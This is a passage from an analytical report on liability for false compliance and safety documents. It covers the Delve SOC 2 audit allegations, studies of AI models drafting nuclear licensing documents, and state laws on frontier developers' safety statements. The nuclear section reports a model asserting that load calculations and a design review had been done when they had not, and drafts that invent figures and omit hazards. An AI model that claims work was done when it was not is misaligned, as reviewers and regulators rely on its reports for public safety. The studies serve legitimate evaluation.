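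DeepDelver also alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's tests and final conclusion while the client's signature, company description and network diagram were still missing. In other drafts, someone had entered "g" or "sdf" as the company's name, and those letters appeared in the finished text. Engineers often test software with nonsense input, so those drafts show only that a script produced the documents. The drafts for real clients matter more because they suggest that the conclusions came before the evidence.

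### Board meetings that never happened

Delve asked each client to record a board meeting in its software, using a form that came with default minutes covering budgets, risk and strategy. The client had to add the attendees, the date and who approved the minutes. DeepDelver's company accepted the default text for a meeting that DeepDelver says never took place.

The template for minutes reads much like an agenda and isn't false in itself. It became false evidence when someone entered a date and names for a meeting that hadn't happened. According to DeepDelver, Delve encouraged clients to do this, but the clients supplied the invented details.

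DeepDelver also alleges that some employees never did the required training, background checks or laptop checks, and that Delve marked them all as complete with identical boilerplate evidence. If so, Delve would have less of an excuse, because the client may not have known about the false entries. Delve also allegedly gave clients a public "trust page" that listed security measures as complete before the clients had done any work. DeepDelver compared 322 of these pages and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them.

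According to DeepDelver, over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two auditors, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, an international security standard. The post alleges that both approved what Delve sent them, and that the final SOC 2 reports differed from the drafts only by a digital signature. It also alleges that both firms operate from India, although Delve called its auditors US-based. An auditor's location shows little about the quality of its tests, but it may affect whether a customer can sue it. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

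### Delve's account of its role

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. Delve says its software collects information from clients, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides "a draft report for customers to edit". It says licensed auditors, chosen by the client from Delve's network or elsewhere, then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve attributes the similar wording to common standards and to templates that the auditors provide. It says its default minutes and policies are only starting points, which clients are responsible for reviewing and changing.

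Much of this is plausible. Hundreds of small software companies may well need similar controls, and an auditor could save time by keeping "no exceptions noted" in a template and changing it whenever a test fails. But Delve's response doesn't directly address whether its drafts contained test results before anyone ran the tests. The auditors' working papers should settle that. The identical wording proves very little if those papers include dated records and samples for each client, but if they contain nothing, the reports describe tests that nobody ran.

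About two weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve admitted that it had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. It announced that it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering clients free repeat audits and stopping "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The announcement confirmed that such automation existed, but not that it had written anyone's conclusions.

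The same statement alleges that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign. If true, this is a reason to suspect that DeepDelver chose the most damaging examples. It wouldn't show that the reports were forged, and Delve refers to the leaked spreadsheet as its own. DeepDelver's anonymity also weakens the evidence, since nobody can question the author under oath about what Delve's staff advised.

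Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, soon removed the company from its directory, which one of Delve's founders described as "parting ways" (The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026)). Several clients announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. They may have left because they believed the allegations, or because their own customers would no longer accept a Delve report.

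### Whether it matters how much AI Delve used

Delve advertised its product as "AI-native", but DeepDelver claims it contained little AI. According to DeepDelver, clients mostly filled in forms and uploaded screenshots, and a script copied their details into a standard report. Delve disputes this, citing more than 600 automated tests.

How much AI was used to produce a report does not affect whether it was false, but it could greatly affect what Delve knew. A template, unlike a test invented by a model, has a human author, who in this case would have known that it contained results for companies that had not yet become clients. DeepDelver's claim about AI would therefore make Delve's position worse.

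The AI tool that DeepDelver found useful answered about 70% of the questions in a customer's security questionnaire. It allegedly drew on Delve's default policies, so it described penetration tests and backup drills that the company had never done. The tool seems to have repeated the policies correctly, so testing the model for invented answers would not have revealed that the policies were false. Someone would have had to compare them with what the company actually did.

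Exaggerating how much AI a product uses can create separate liability. In 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting AI as a working product (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026)). A health company formerly called Sema4 agreed to pay $4.8 million to investors who accused it of claiming to run an AI platform that didn't exist (Law360, *Health Data Co. Inks $4.8M Settlement To End Investor Suit*). The investors who put $32 million into Delve in July 2025 could bring a similar claim even if every audit report was sound, but they would have to show that Delve had misrepresented its AI and that they had relied on the misrepresentation.

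### The platform

Delve's clients could sue it for breach of contract or misrepresentation if it promised them genuine audits and arranged sham ones. DeepDelver's company paid Delve $6,000, but its losses were larger. It reports losing several sales when customers asked for evidence it didn't have, then spending more than 200 hours doing the work properly.

Delve could reply that its clients accepted the templates and were responsible for correcting them. That defense is reasonable for the board minutes, since any client knows whether its board met, but weak for training records that Delve allegedly completed itself.

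If a client used a false report to win federal money, Delve could also face a False Claims Act suit for causing the false claim, as eClinicalWorks did. Delve's chief executive told clients by email that many customers used their reports to prove compliance to "federal institutions". A claimant could cite this to show that Delve expected the government to rely on the reports, but would still have to prove that Delve knew they were false.

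### The client who clicked "accept"

A client has the least excuse for false statements about itself. Unlike the doctors who used eClinicalWorks, the founders of a five-person company know without an expert's help whether they have held a board meeting. They may be less sure what an "endpoint security solution" is, so a court could believe that they honestly accepted a false statement about one.

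DeepDelver's company could not make that argument about its policies. DeepDelver writes that the company adopted them although "we knew we'd technically be lying about our security" to anyone who read them. The company also sent customers the false questionnaire answers. Under the test in *SuperValu*, that would be actual knowledge, regardless of Delve's encouragement. That knowledge could also weaken the company's claim against Delve, because courts often refuse to compensate claimants for wrongdoing they took part in.

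An honest client could still owe its customers damages if it had promised them certain controls by contract. A client that handles health data may also have broken HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, by lacking the protections the law requires. The Tech notes that violations can lead to up to ten years in prison. That maximum is for people who misuse health data for gain or to cause harm, so a client that only trusted a bad report would mainly risk civil penalties.

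### The client's customer

The customer's simplest claim is usually against the company it bought from, because the two have a contract. Misrepresentation would be harder to prove. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at the report and "just tick some internal box". Such a customer may have relied on the report's existence but would struggle to prove that a particular false test result influenced its decision.

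A class action filed in federal court in Texas on April 5, 2026 (a date confirmed by a Law360 docket listing) concerns a data breach at Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI companies. In late March, hackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library maintained by Berrie AI, and used it to steal login details. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The suit names Mercor, Berrie AI and Delve, which had helped LiteLLM obtain its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate, according to ComplianceHub, a compliance news site.

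The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. That number matches DeepDelver's count of leaked SOC 2 reports, so it is probably not independent evidence. To hold Delve liable, the claimants would have to connect a false certificate to the theft:

1. LiteLLM's certificate or report gave a false picture of its security.
2. With an honest audit, Berrie AI would have fixed the weakness that the hackers used, or Mercor would have avoided LiteLLM.
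3. The hackers would then not have obtained the data from Mercor.
4. The people whose data they took suffered losses as a result.

The second step looks hardest to prove. Companies with genuine SOC 2 reports get hacked too, and developers often install a free library without asking who audited it. Mercor wasn't a Delve client. The complaint alleges that LiteLLM displayed its certifications to users such as Mercor, but the claimants would need evidence that someone at Mercor considered them.

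After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and announced that it would get recertified through a competitor. The complaint treats this as an implicit acknowledgment that the old certifications were inadequate. Federal evidence rules generally bar claimants from using a defendant's later precautions to prove fault, so a jury may never hear this argument. The same rule could exclude evidence of most of Delve's April reforms, though not necessarily its admission that it "fell short".

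ComplianceHub noted in April 2026 that the allegations were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. Neither its coverage nor The Tech's from the same month mentions an official investigation of Delve.

### The auditor, and why customers seldom sue one

The Texas suit doesn't name an audit firm, although only an auditor could attest that the tests had taken place. If an auditor signed reports without testing anything, its client could sue for breach of contract and a state licensing board could revoke its licence. An auditor with hundreds of Delve clients would also have seen nearly identical board minutes again and again, a warning sign that was not available to a client who saw only one set. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for overlooking warning signs in a single manufacturer's records.

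American law gives a client's customers much less help. They normally have no contract with the auditor, so they have to sue for negligence or fraud. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants over a borrower's false balance sheet, and New York's highest court refused to impose a duty of care. The court feared that one careless mistake could make accountants liable to an unlimited number of strangers. New York later allowed claims where the accountant knew that a particular party would rely on its work for a particular purpose, and its dealings with that party showed this knowledge. Many other states extend the duty to a limited group who the accountant knows will receive the information.

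A SOC 2 auditor knows that its report is meant for the audited company's customers, and that knowledge should help those customers in states with the broader rule. In New York, a customer that never dealt with the auditor would have a harder time. A fraud claim doesn't require the same relationship, but the customer must prove that the auditor knew its statement was false or had no honest belief in it. A report that describes an inspection that never happened would be good evidence of that.

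Investors face similar obstacles when they sue over company accounts, and judges dismiss most of their cases early, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026). Investors often base their suits on regulators' findings, and there are now fewer of those. The two main federal regulators brought 39 cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before. These regulators mostly police audits of companies' accounts, so even if enforcement picked up, it might not help the customers of a company with a false SOC 2 report.

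Two groups of investors have recently done better. In March 2026 Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders of Scana, a South Carolina utility that had abandoned a nuclear power project. The shareholders alleged that Deloitte dismissed a whistleblower's warning that the project would miss its deadlines, and disregarded evidence supporting the warning. Deloitte stood by its audits and said it settled to avoid further cost, so the settlement doesn't establish fault. It suggests, though, that investors have a better chance when they can identify a specific warning that the auditor ignored. Hundreds of identical board minutes might count as such a warning.

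The other case could matter more to customers who never dealt with the auditor. Investors in Platinum Partners, a $1 billion hedge fund that collapsed in 2016, challenged the accounting firm BDO's work on hard-to-value assets. An arbitration panel found BDO negligent and awarded the investors about $9 million. A New York judge upheld the award in January 2026, and BDO's appeal was pending in April. The investors' lawyer thinks the case could lead to similar suits because it recognises that audited accounts benefit a fund's investors as well as its managers. A software buyer could make the same argument about a SOC 2 report.

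But courts seldom overturn arbitrators for misreading the law, so even if BDO loses its appeal, other judges may not adopt the panel's view of an auditor's duty. A software buyer would also have a harder time proving its losses than an investor whose fund collapsed. And if DeepDelver is right that Delve's auditors had little more than mailboxes in the United States, a customer who won might have trouble collecting.

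## AI-drafted reactor safety documents, and tests of models that write safety cases

DeepDelver found that some large companies asked for a security report and never looked at it, but nuclear regulators read the safety documents they receive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, spent over 250,000 staff hours on one application from the reactor designer NuScale and evaluated about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025). The US Energy Department wants AI to do much of the drafting for future applications.

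In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar and run on Microsoft's cloud, had written a 208-page draft of part of a licence application in one day. A team of people would typically need four to six weeks. Idaho and Argonne national laboratories took part in the demonstration.

The department's own approval process for experimental reactors requires a "documented safety analysis" describing the plant, its hazards and the measures that control them. Experts had already written a preliminary analysis for a generic, hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor. Gordian converted it into the form that the NRC expects for a commercial licence, rather than assessing the reactor's safety from scratch. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the result was a single chapter, chapter 5. The tool also used two other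 safety analyses, federal regulations and the NRC's document database. Experts had instructed it to state only what it could cite and to check its own work.

The tool flagged information that was missing from its sources, inconsistent between them or derived from other figures. The department's announcement does not list these gaps, but a spokesperson said that preliminary analyses are always incomplete. One expert checked the draft and found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", the first issue of a document that people will later revise. The tool sometimes had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. An application that presented the limit as the top of the normal range would leave operators no margin.

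The department did not report how many errors the expert found or how long the check took, so it is hard to know how much of the saving would remain after a full review. It also did not report any comparison with a chapter that people had drafted from the same documents, or any review by NRC staff. A scoring system for Gordian was still in development, as was an AI agent to review its drafts.

The announcement also mentioned a study suggesting that AI could cut drafting time and regulatory review "by as much as 50 percent". The 2025 paper by Sinha Roy and colleagues uses almost the same words, but it is a plan for testing a different tool and has no results.

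### One chapter for a test reactor

Under the 2025 plan, Idaho National Laboratory would use a Microsoft tool to write the preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a facility in Idaho for testing small reactors. The Energy Department had already approved an original version of the analysis, and experts who had not worked on that version would compare the two. Department staff would then review the tool's version as if it were a real submission.

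The laboratory ended up doing a smaller study, which Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a report with the same main title. They had the tool write only the chapter that introduces the plant and its safety case. They used a new template, so they had no approved chapter to compare the result with, and they report no mock review. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government's secure cloud offered only older models.

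The tool made some serious mistakes. In one section it put the maximum leak rate of the containment building at 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, when the design document set it at 5,500 and no source contained the higher figure. Nuclear safety analysts reviewing the chapter found descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which the gas reactor's design does not rely on. One objected that the chapter gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20. The text also contained fragments of the AI agents' conversations with each other.

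The analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would take about half as long as writing the chapter by hand, though nobody timed them. The people who ran the tool were not nuclear safety specialists and wrote its instructions without the analysts' help.

Sinha Roy and colleagues also gave one section to two newer models and scored all three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Measure | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
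|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The comparison covered only one section, but the two newer models did clearly better, and both gave the correct leak rate. GPT-5.2 got full marks for correctness even though it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. A reviewer who only checked its sentences against the sources would not have noticed the omission.

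The researchers also varied how closely a source passage had to match a request before the tool would use it. With a loose setting, the tool added features common to many nuclear plants, such as decontamination facilities, without clear support in this plant's documents. With the strictest setting, it stayed closer to its sources but omitted details such as the wind and snow loads. A company officer signing the document would not see these settings, so someone would need to tell her which ones the drafters used and why.

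### Calculations that nobody performed

Plant operators must ask the NRC to amend their licences before making certain changes, such as increasing a reactor's power. In another study from the Idaho laboratory, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could draft these requests.

A model drafted a section for the Farley plant about the mechanisms that move the control rods, with the same section from other plants' requests as examples. The draft stated that updated loads were within the allowable limits, but nobody had calculated them. It also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of the correct 541.1°F.

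The researchers then gave the model ten pages that a search tool had found in Farley's own documents. The temperature was still wrong, at 553.8°F, and the draft now cited the wrong edition of the engineering code. It also falsely stated that someone had reviewed the existing design conditions for the effect of the power increase. A smaller model that the laboratory had trained on NRC documents essentially copied another plant's section.

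The invented calculation is worse than the wrong temperature. A reviewer with the plant's documents could look up the temperature and correct it, but might well accept the sentence about loads because it contains no number. That sentence also sounds right, since similar ones appear in other plants' approved requests, where engineers presumably had done the calculations. To find this error, a reviewer has to ask for the calculation.

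Other tests measured what the models knew:

- One model extracted 450 facts from Farley's request and turned them into questions, and a different model graded the answers out of 100. The best average was 58.7, from a system based on GPT-4o. Giving that system retrieved documents lowered its score to 52.7 or 46.3, depending on the search method.
- The researchers asked five systems for the design pressure of the containment at six plants or groups of reactors. One system got all six right, one got four and the other three got two each. When the researchers added the unit "in psig" to a question that the best system had answered correctly, it got the answer wrong.
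- They also had models draft the whole technical attachment to Farley's request, and measured how similar the drafts were to the real one. Retrieving documents made no significant difference. As the researchers point out, this kind of score is poor at detecting small changes such as a wrong plant-specific number.

Mapes and colleagues used models from early 2025 or earlier, so the models' scores are a poor guide to how often today's models make mistakes. The kinds of mistakes those models made are more useful, because they suggest what a reviewer should look for.

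### Drafting with visible gaps

Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, tried to design a drafting system around these weaknesses. They used it on a real project, the final safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. It works in four steps:

1. Software divides about 140 documents into passages and labels each one with its source and location.
2. For each section, the software searches for passages on the topics that the NRC requires, and warns the user if it finds too little evidence.
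3. A model writes the section from those passages. It has to cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever the information is not available.
4. The software flags sentences that don't resemble any of the passages, and quantities that differ between sections.

The model drafted 47 of the report's 53 sections in about 90 minutes and left 201 markers for missing information across 28 sections. The software also found three conflicts, including two different figures for the reactor's rated power. Mandelli and colleagues argue that a human author might have written around the missing information so smoothly that nobody noticed the gaps until much later. This seems right, and marking the gaps is an advantage over ordinary drafting.

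The researchers still counted four critical factual errors in the system's output, as well as six unsupported claims about systems that the reactor doesn't have. One section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, when it is low-enriched. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide mixed into polyethylene.

The fuel errors occurred because the search had found general NRC guidance on other types of reactor. The false sentence about enrichment may therefore have cited a real document that was correct about another reactor. The similarity check might not catch such an error, because a sentence about highly enriched fuel looks very much like one about low-enriched fuel. A reviewer would have to open the cited document and check whether it applies to this reactor.

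The researchers fixed the problems they had found by making the instructions more specific and redrafting nine sections. They report that no unsupported claims remained. They do not report a check by anyone outside the project, so errors they weren't looking for may still be there.

### Safety cases outside nuclear power

Researchers have also had models write and review safety cases for other industries. These researchers often use the broader term "assurance case", which covers security and reliability as well as safety.

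*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests, in which a model wrote 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The cases argued that the system met seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) referred to a source. The researchers say this measures traceability and does not show that the evidence is correct. They treat the other 49 items as a useful sign of where the company's documents may have gaps.

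They also trained a second model to judge whether each claim followed from the evidence beneath it. Its judgments matched an independent auditor's records 88% of the time, but the test had no more than 30 pairs of statements. The product's manager rated the words the second model had relied on at about 3 out of 5 as explanations. The manufacturer is allowed to assess this product itself, so if it signed a false AI-written case, there might be no outside assessor to notice.

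Models have done fairly well as reviewers, at least on the measures researchers chose. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models formal rules for reviewing assurance cases from healthcare, car making and computing, then scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. A coherent and informative review can also miss the most serious flaw, so a signer can't tell from these scores how many real flaws a model would find.

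*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about assurance cases or attempts to find flaws in them. In many studies the models produced useful ideas quickly but missed rare hazards, repeated themselves or proposed weak safeguards. Most tests used small or public examples, which the models may have seen in training. The missed hazards are the most worrying result for anyone signing a safety case, because the hazards people forget to list are often rare ones too.

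### How well people check

Nearly everyone who builds these tools expects experts to review the output, but there is little evidence about how well experts do this. In a literature review published in March 2025, the NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman found no study of how automation affects the performance of people who supervise the writing or assessment of safety arguments. They warned that using language models could "set the human up to fail". The safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf cite this review in their critical report on AI and nuclear power, written for the AI Now Institute in 2025.

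The later experiments do not fill this gap. The analysts in Idaho found many errors, but nobody had a complete list of the errors in the chapter, so it is impossible to say how many they missed, or which ones. The same is true of the expert who checked Gordian's draft.

Two experts can judge the same AI output differently, as a 2024 study shows. A model generated 171 possible flaws in two safety arguments, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system of CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts scored how well each item described the flaw, where it was and why it mattered. Each score was 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

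Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far the experts agreed beyond what chance would produce. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the reasons why the cruise-control flaws mattered, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 items, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, chance alone would have produced about 57%:

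kappa = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The highest kappa in the study was 0.442, which indicates only moderate agreement. This may be less alarming than it looks. Most of the scores were 1 or 2, so the experts mainly disagreed about whether a point was generic or specific, and they might agree much more about whether a leak rate was wrong. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to imitate the experts' scores more consistently, but consistent scores aren't necessarily correct, especially if the experts disagreed about what made a good answer.

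A company could fairly easily estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 20 realistic errors in an AI-drafted safety case before the review, and its experts find 16 of them, or 80%, along with 8 errors that nobody planted. If the genuine errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the draft contained about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 genuine errors, and the reviewers missed about two. The estimate would be too low if genuine errors are harder to find, as invented calculations and missing hazards probably are. Even so, the officer signing the safety case would know much more about it than if she knew only that an expert had read it.

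The regulator may soon use AI too. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists generative AI for reviewing power increases and licence renewals among the uses it is developing or already implementing. A second model might catch errors that tired people miss. But most existing reactors are large and water-cooled, and if both models were trained mainly on documents about them, neither may flag a document that describes boric acid control in a small gas reactor.

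### Who answers for a reactor application

In 2025, three legal rules largely determined who answered for a false statement in an NRC application. An executive order that May told the commission to reform its regulations, so the wording of two of them may have changed since:

- **The oath.** The Atomic Energy Act requires companies to apply for reactor licences under oath or affirmation. An authorised officer signs for the company, and can face prosecution for swearing to something she knows is false.
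- **The accuracy rule, 10 CFR 50.9.** Information that an applicant or licence holder gives the commission must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This duty falls on the company.
- **The deliberate-misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5.** This covers individuals as well as companies, including contractors, suppliers and their employees. They must not deliberately submit information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC, or deliberately cause an applicant to break the commission's rules.

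False information can violate the accuracy rule even if no one knew it was false. The commission had already taken this approach in 1976, in a case about a geological fault at the site of the North Anna plant in Virginia. It held that the plant's owner could be liable for false statements and omissions without knowing that they were false, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1978.

Suppose an AI tool is drafting an application for a gas-cooled reactor and can't find a figure for how well the graphite in the core conducts heat after years of radiation. It invents one, 40 watts per metre per degree, and cites a real report that doesn't contain it. The correct figure is 25. Engineers use the invented number to calculate how hot the fuel would get in an accident. If 10,000 watts flow through each square metre of a graphite layer half a metre thick, the temperature difference across the layer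 is:

10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 40 = 125°C

With the correct figure, the temperature difference across the layer is 200°C. If the cooler side is at 1,425°C, the application puts the fuel side at 1,550°C, comfortably below a limit of 1,600°C. The fuel side would actually reach 1,625°C.

The company has broken the accuracy rule because the figure is wrong and material. It is material because it determines whether the fuel appears to stay below its limit. An invented figure for handrail paint probably wouldn't be material. The company can't defend itself by showing that the tool's vendor, its engineers and its officers all believed the figure, although their honesty could reduce the penalty.

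The officer who swore to the application has not committed perjury if she sincerely believed it, even though it contained a false statement. The company could still lose its licence, because the Atomic Energy Act allows the commission to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application.

Nobody has broken the misconduct rule so far, because nobody acted deliberately. That could change if an engineer opened the cited report, saw that the figure wasn't there and left it in to meet a deadline. She would have known that the citation was false, though she might argue that she didn't know the figure was wrong. The NRC's reviewers rely on citations to decide what to check.

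The misconduct rule could also apply to the tool's vendor, if it knowingly supplied its services for the application. If the vendor's engineers knew that the tool invented missing properties and they hid this from customers, the vendor's position would resemble that of eClinicalWorks. Because carelessness would not be enough, a vendor that had never tested for invented properties would probably escape this rule, and only the company that relied on its tool would have to answer to the NRC.

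The word "complete" in the accuracy rule matters for systems that mark their own gaps. If the tool had written that the conductivity was not available, the draft would have been incomplete but not misleading, and the engineers could have measured it or asked a supplier. An engineer who deletes such a marker and lets the model write as if nothing were missing makes the omission harder to find. If she knows that the missing information matters to the NRC, she may well be breaking the misconduct rule too. A company that uses such a system should therefore record every marker and how it was resolved.

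The accuracy rule also requires the company to notify the commission within two working days if, after submission, it identifies information with significant implications for public safety, such as a risk that its fuel could overheat.

### Whether writing the document is part of the safety work

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that accuracy is only part of the problem, because the documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. Engineers who write a safety case have to identify the hazards, compare designs and explain why the one they chose is safe. If a model writes the safety case, the company may get an acceptable document without anyone having done this thinking. UK nuclear rules require a plant's operator to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards", and an operator that had only read a model's explanation might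 be unable to do so.

They also doubt that expert review can make up for this, partly because of automation bias. They expect careful review to take longer than writing the documents without AI, and cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. That study tested tools from early 2025, and the analysts in Idaho expected to save time. But the analysts were estimating the time needed to finish a chapter, and had not been asked to find every error in it.

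The developers reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy describes its approach as one in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Mandelli and colleagues argue that the model in their system only puts evidence into words, and that the authority comes from the documents it cites. A reviewer can trace any cited claim to its source without trusting the model's reasoning, and can spend more time on the gaps the system has marked.

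This is a good answer to some of the criticism. Tracing every number to its source is tedious, and engineers probably don't learn much about a reactor by copying its rated power into several chapters. Gordian also started from safety analyses that experts had written, so people had already done much of the thinking that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect. Their objection is much stronger when a model writes the original analysis, which the Nuclear News report describes as one of the longer-term plans for the technology.

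Citations can't replace the thinking in that case, because they show where a statement came from but not whether the list of hazards is complete. The gap markers have the same limit. The system in Idaho looked for topics that the NRC already required, so it could report that a required topic had no evidence, but not that the reactor had a hazard nobody had thought to list.

Better models will weaken the objection about accuracy but may strengthen the one about understanding. Correcting a bad draft makes an engineer think about the reactor, so an engineer who finds nothing to correct may learn very little. A company could keep its engineers involved by having them write the hazard list and the main argument before they see the model's version, then compare the two. This would save less time than having the model draft first, but the engineers would form their own view of what could go wrong,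 and the model might still find something they had missed.

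## State laws on what AI developers say about safety

California, New York and Illinois have banned AI developers from making false statements about the dangers of their own models. Their laws excuse some honest mistakes, whereas a company applying for a reactor licence can break the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accuracy rule by submitting a false figure that everyone involved believed. If an AI developer publishes a false result because it trusted an AI evaluator, its liability will depend largely on how carefully it checked the evaluator.

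The bans apply to frontier developers, the companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in revenue the year before count as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A business that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out.

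### Three bans in nearly the same words

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text, which bans two kinds of "materially false or misleading statement":

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its own framework.

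New York and Illinois copied both bans almost word for word. New York's bans are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a 2026 amendment that rewrote an earlier law. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The version cited here is the one the state Senate passed, and some details may have changed before the governor signed the bill in July 2026. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

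The bans apply to interviews and social media posts as well as official reports, but they cover only a narrow range of subjects. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer that falsely claimed its chatbot never invents court cases would not break these bans.

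| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (Senate version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits | Not for the penalty | Act creates none | Act creates none |
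| Employees who report violations | Protected from retaliation | No protection in the Act | Protected from retaliation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under these provisions. All three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so a customer or investor could still sue for fraud or breach of contract.

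Most developers will probably publish one report for all three states, so a single false sentence could violate all three laws. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. Five separate violations in each state could cost $5 million in California and $13 million in each of the others, or $31 million in total. It is unclear from the penalty clauses whether five false sentences in one report count as five violations or one. Either total would be small for the largest developers, and none of the three laws caps penalties as a share of turnover, whereas the EU AI Act does for large companies.

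Attorneys general may struggle to find out that a statement is false. California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation, but neither state offers them a share of the penalty, which whistleblowers can earn under the False Claims Act. California also removed contractors from its protections before passing the bill, so an outside evaluator's employee who saw a developer misreport her results would have less protection than the developer's own staff.

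The laws may not survive in their present form. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets for a federal challenge, because the Trump administration has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### New York drops "knowingly"

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The National Law Review reports that this version banned false statements and materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required, but only if the developer had acted "knowingly". Hochul had already agreed on changes with legislators, complaining that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendment, which removed "knowingly"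 from the ban.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The lower penalties were a concession to developers, but the amendment also made false-statement violations easier to prove. Under the original wording, the attorney general would have needed to show that the developer knew its statement was false. If an AI agent had invented a test result and nobody had noticed, the developer would have had a strong defence. Under the amended law, the attorney general can start by showing that a statement was false and material, and the developer then has to qualify for an exception for statements made in good faith.

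The amended ban also covers statements outside the required documents. It no longer mentions omissions, but a developer can still mislead readers by leaving something out, as in the half-truths the Supreme Court described in *Escobar*. For example, a developer that reports nine reassuring tests but omits an alarming tenth has probably made a misleading statement.

### The good-faith exception

The exception first appeared in California, late in the bill's passage. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, set out a ban on false statements with no exception at all. What the developer knew would have affected only the size of the penalty:

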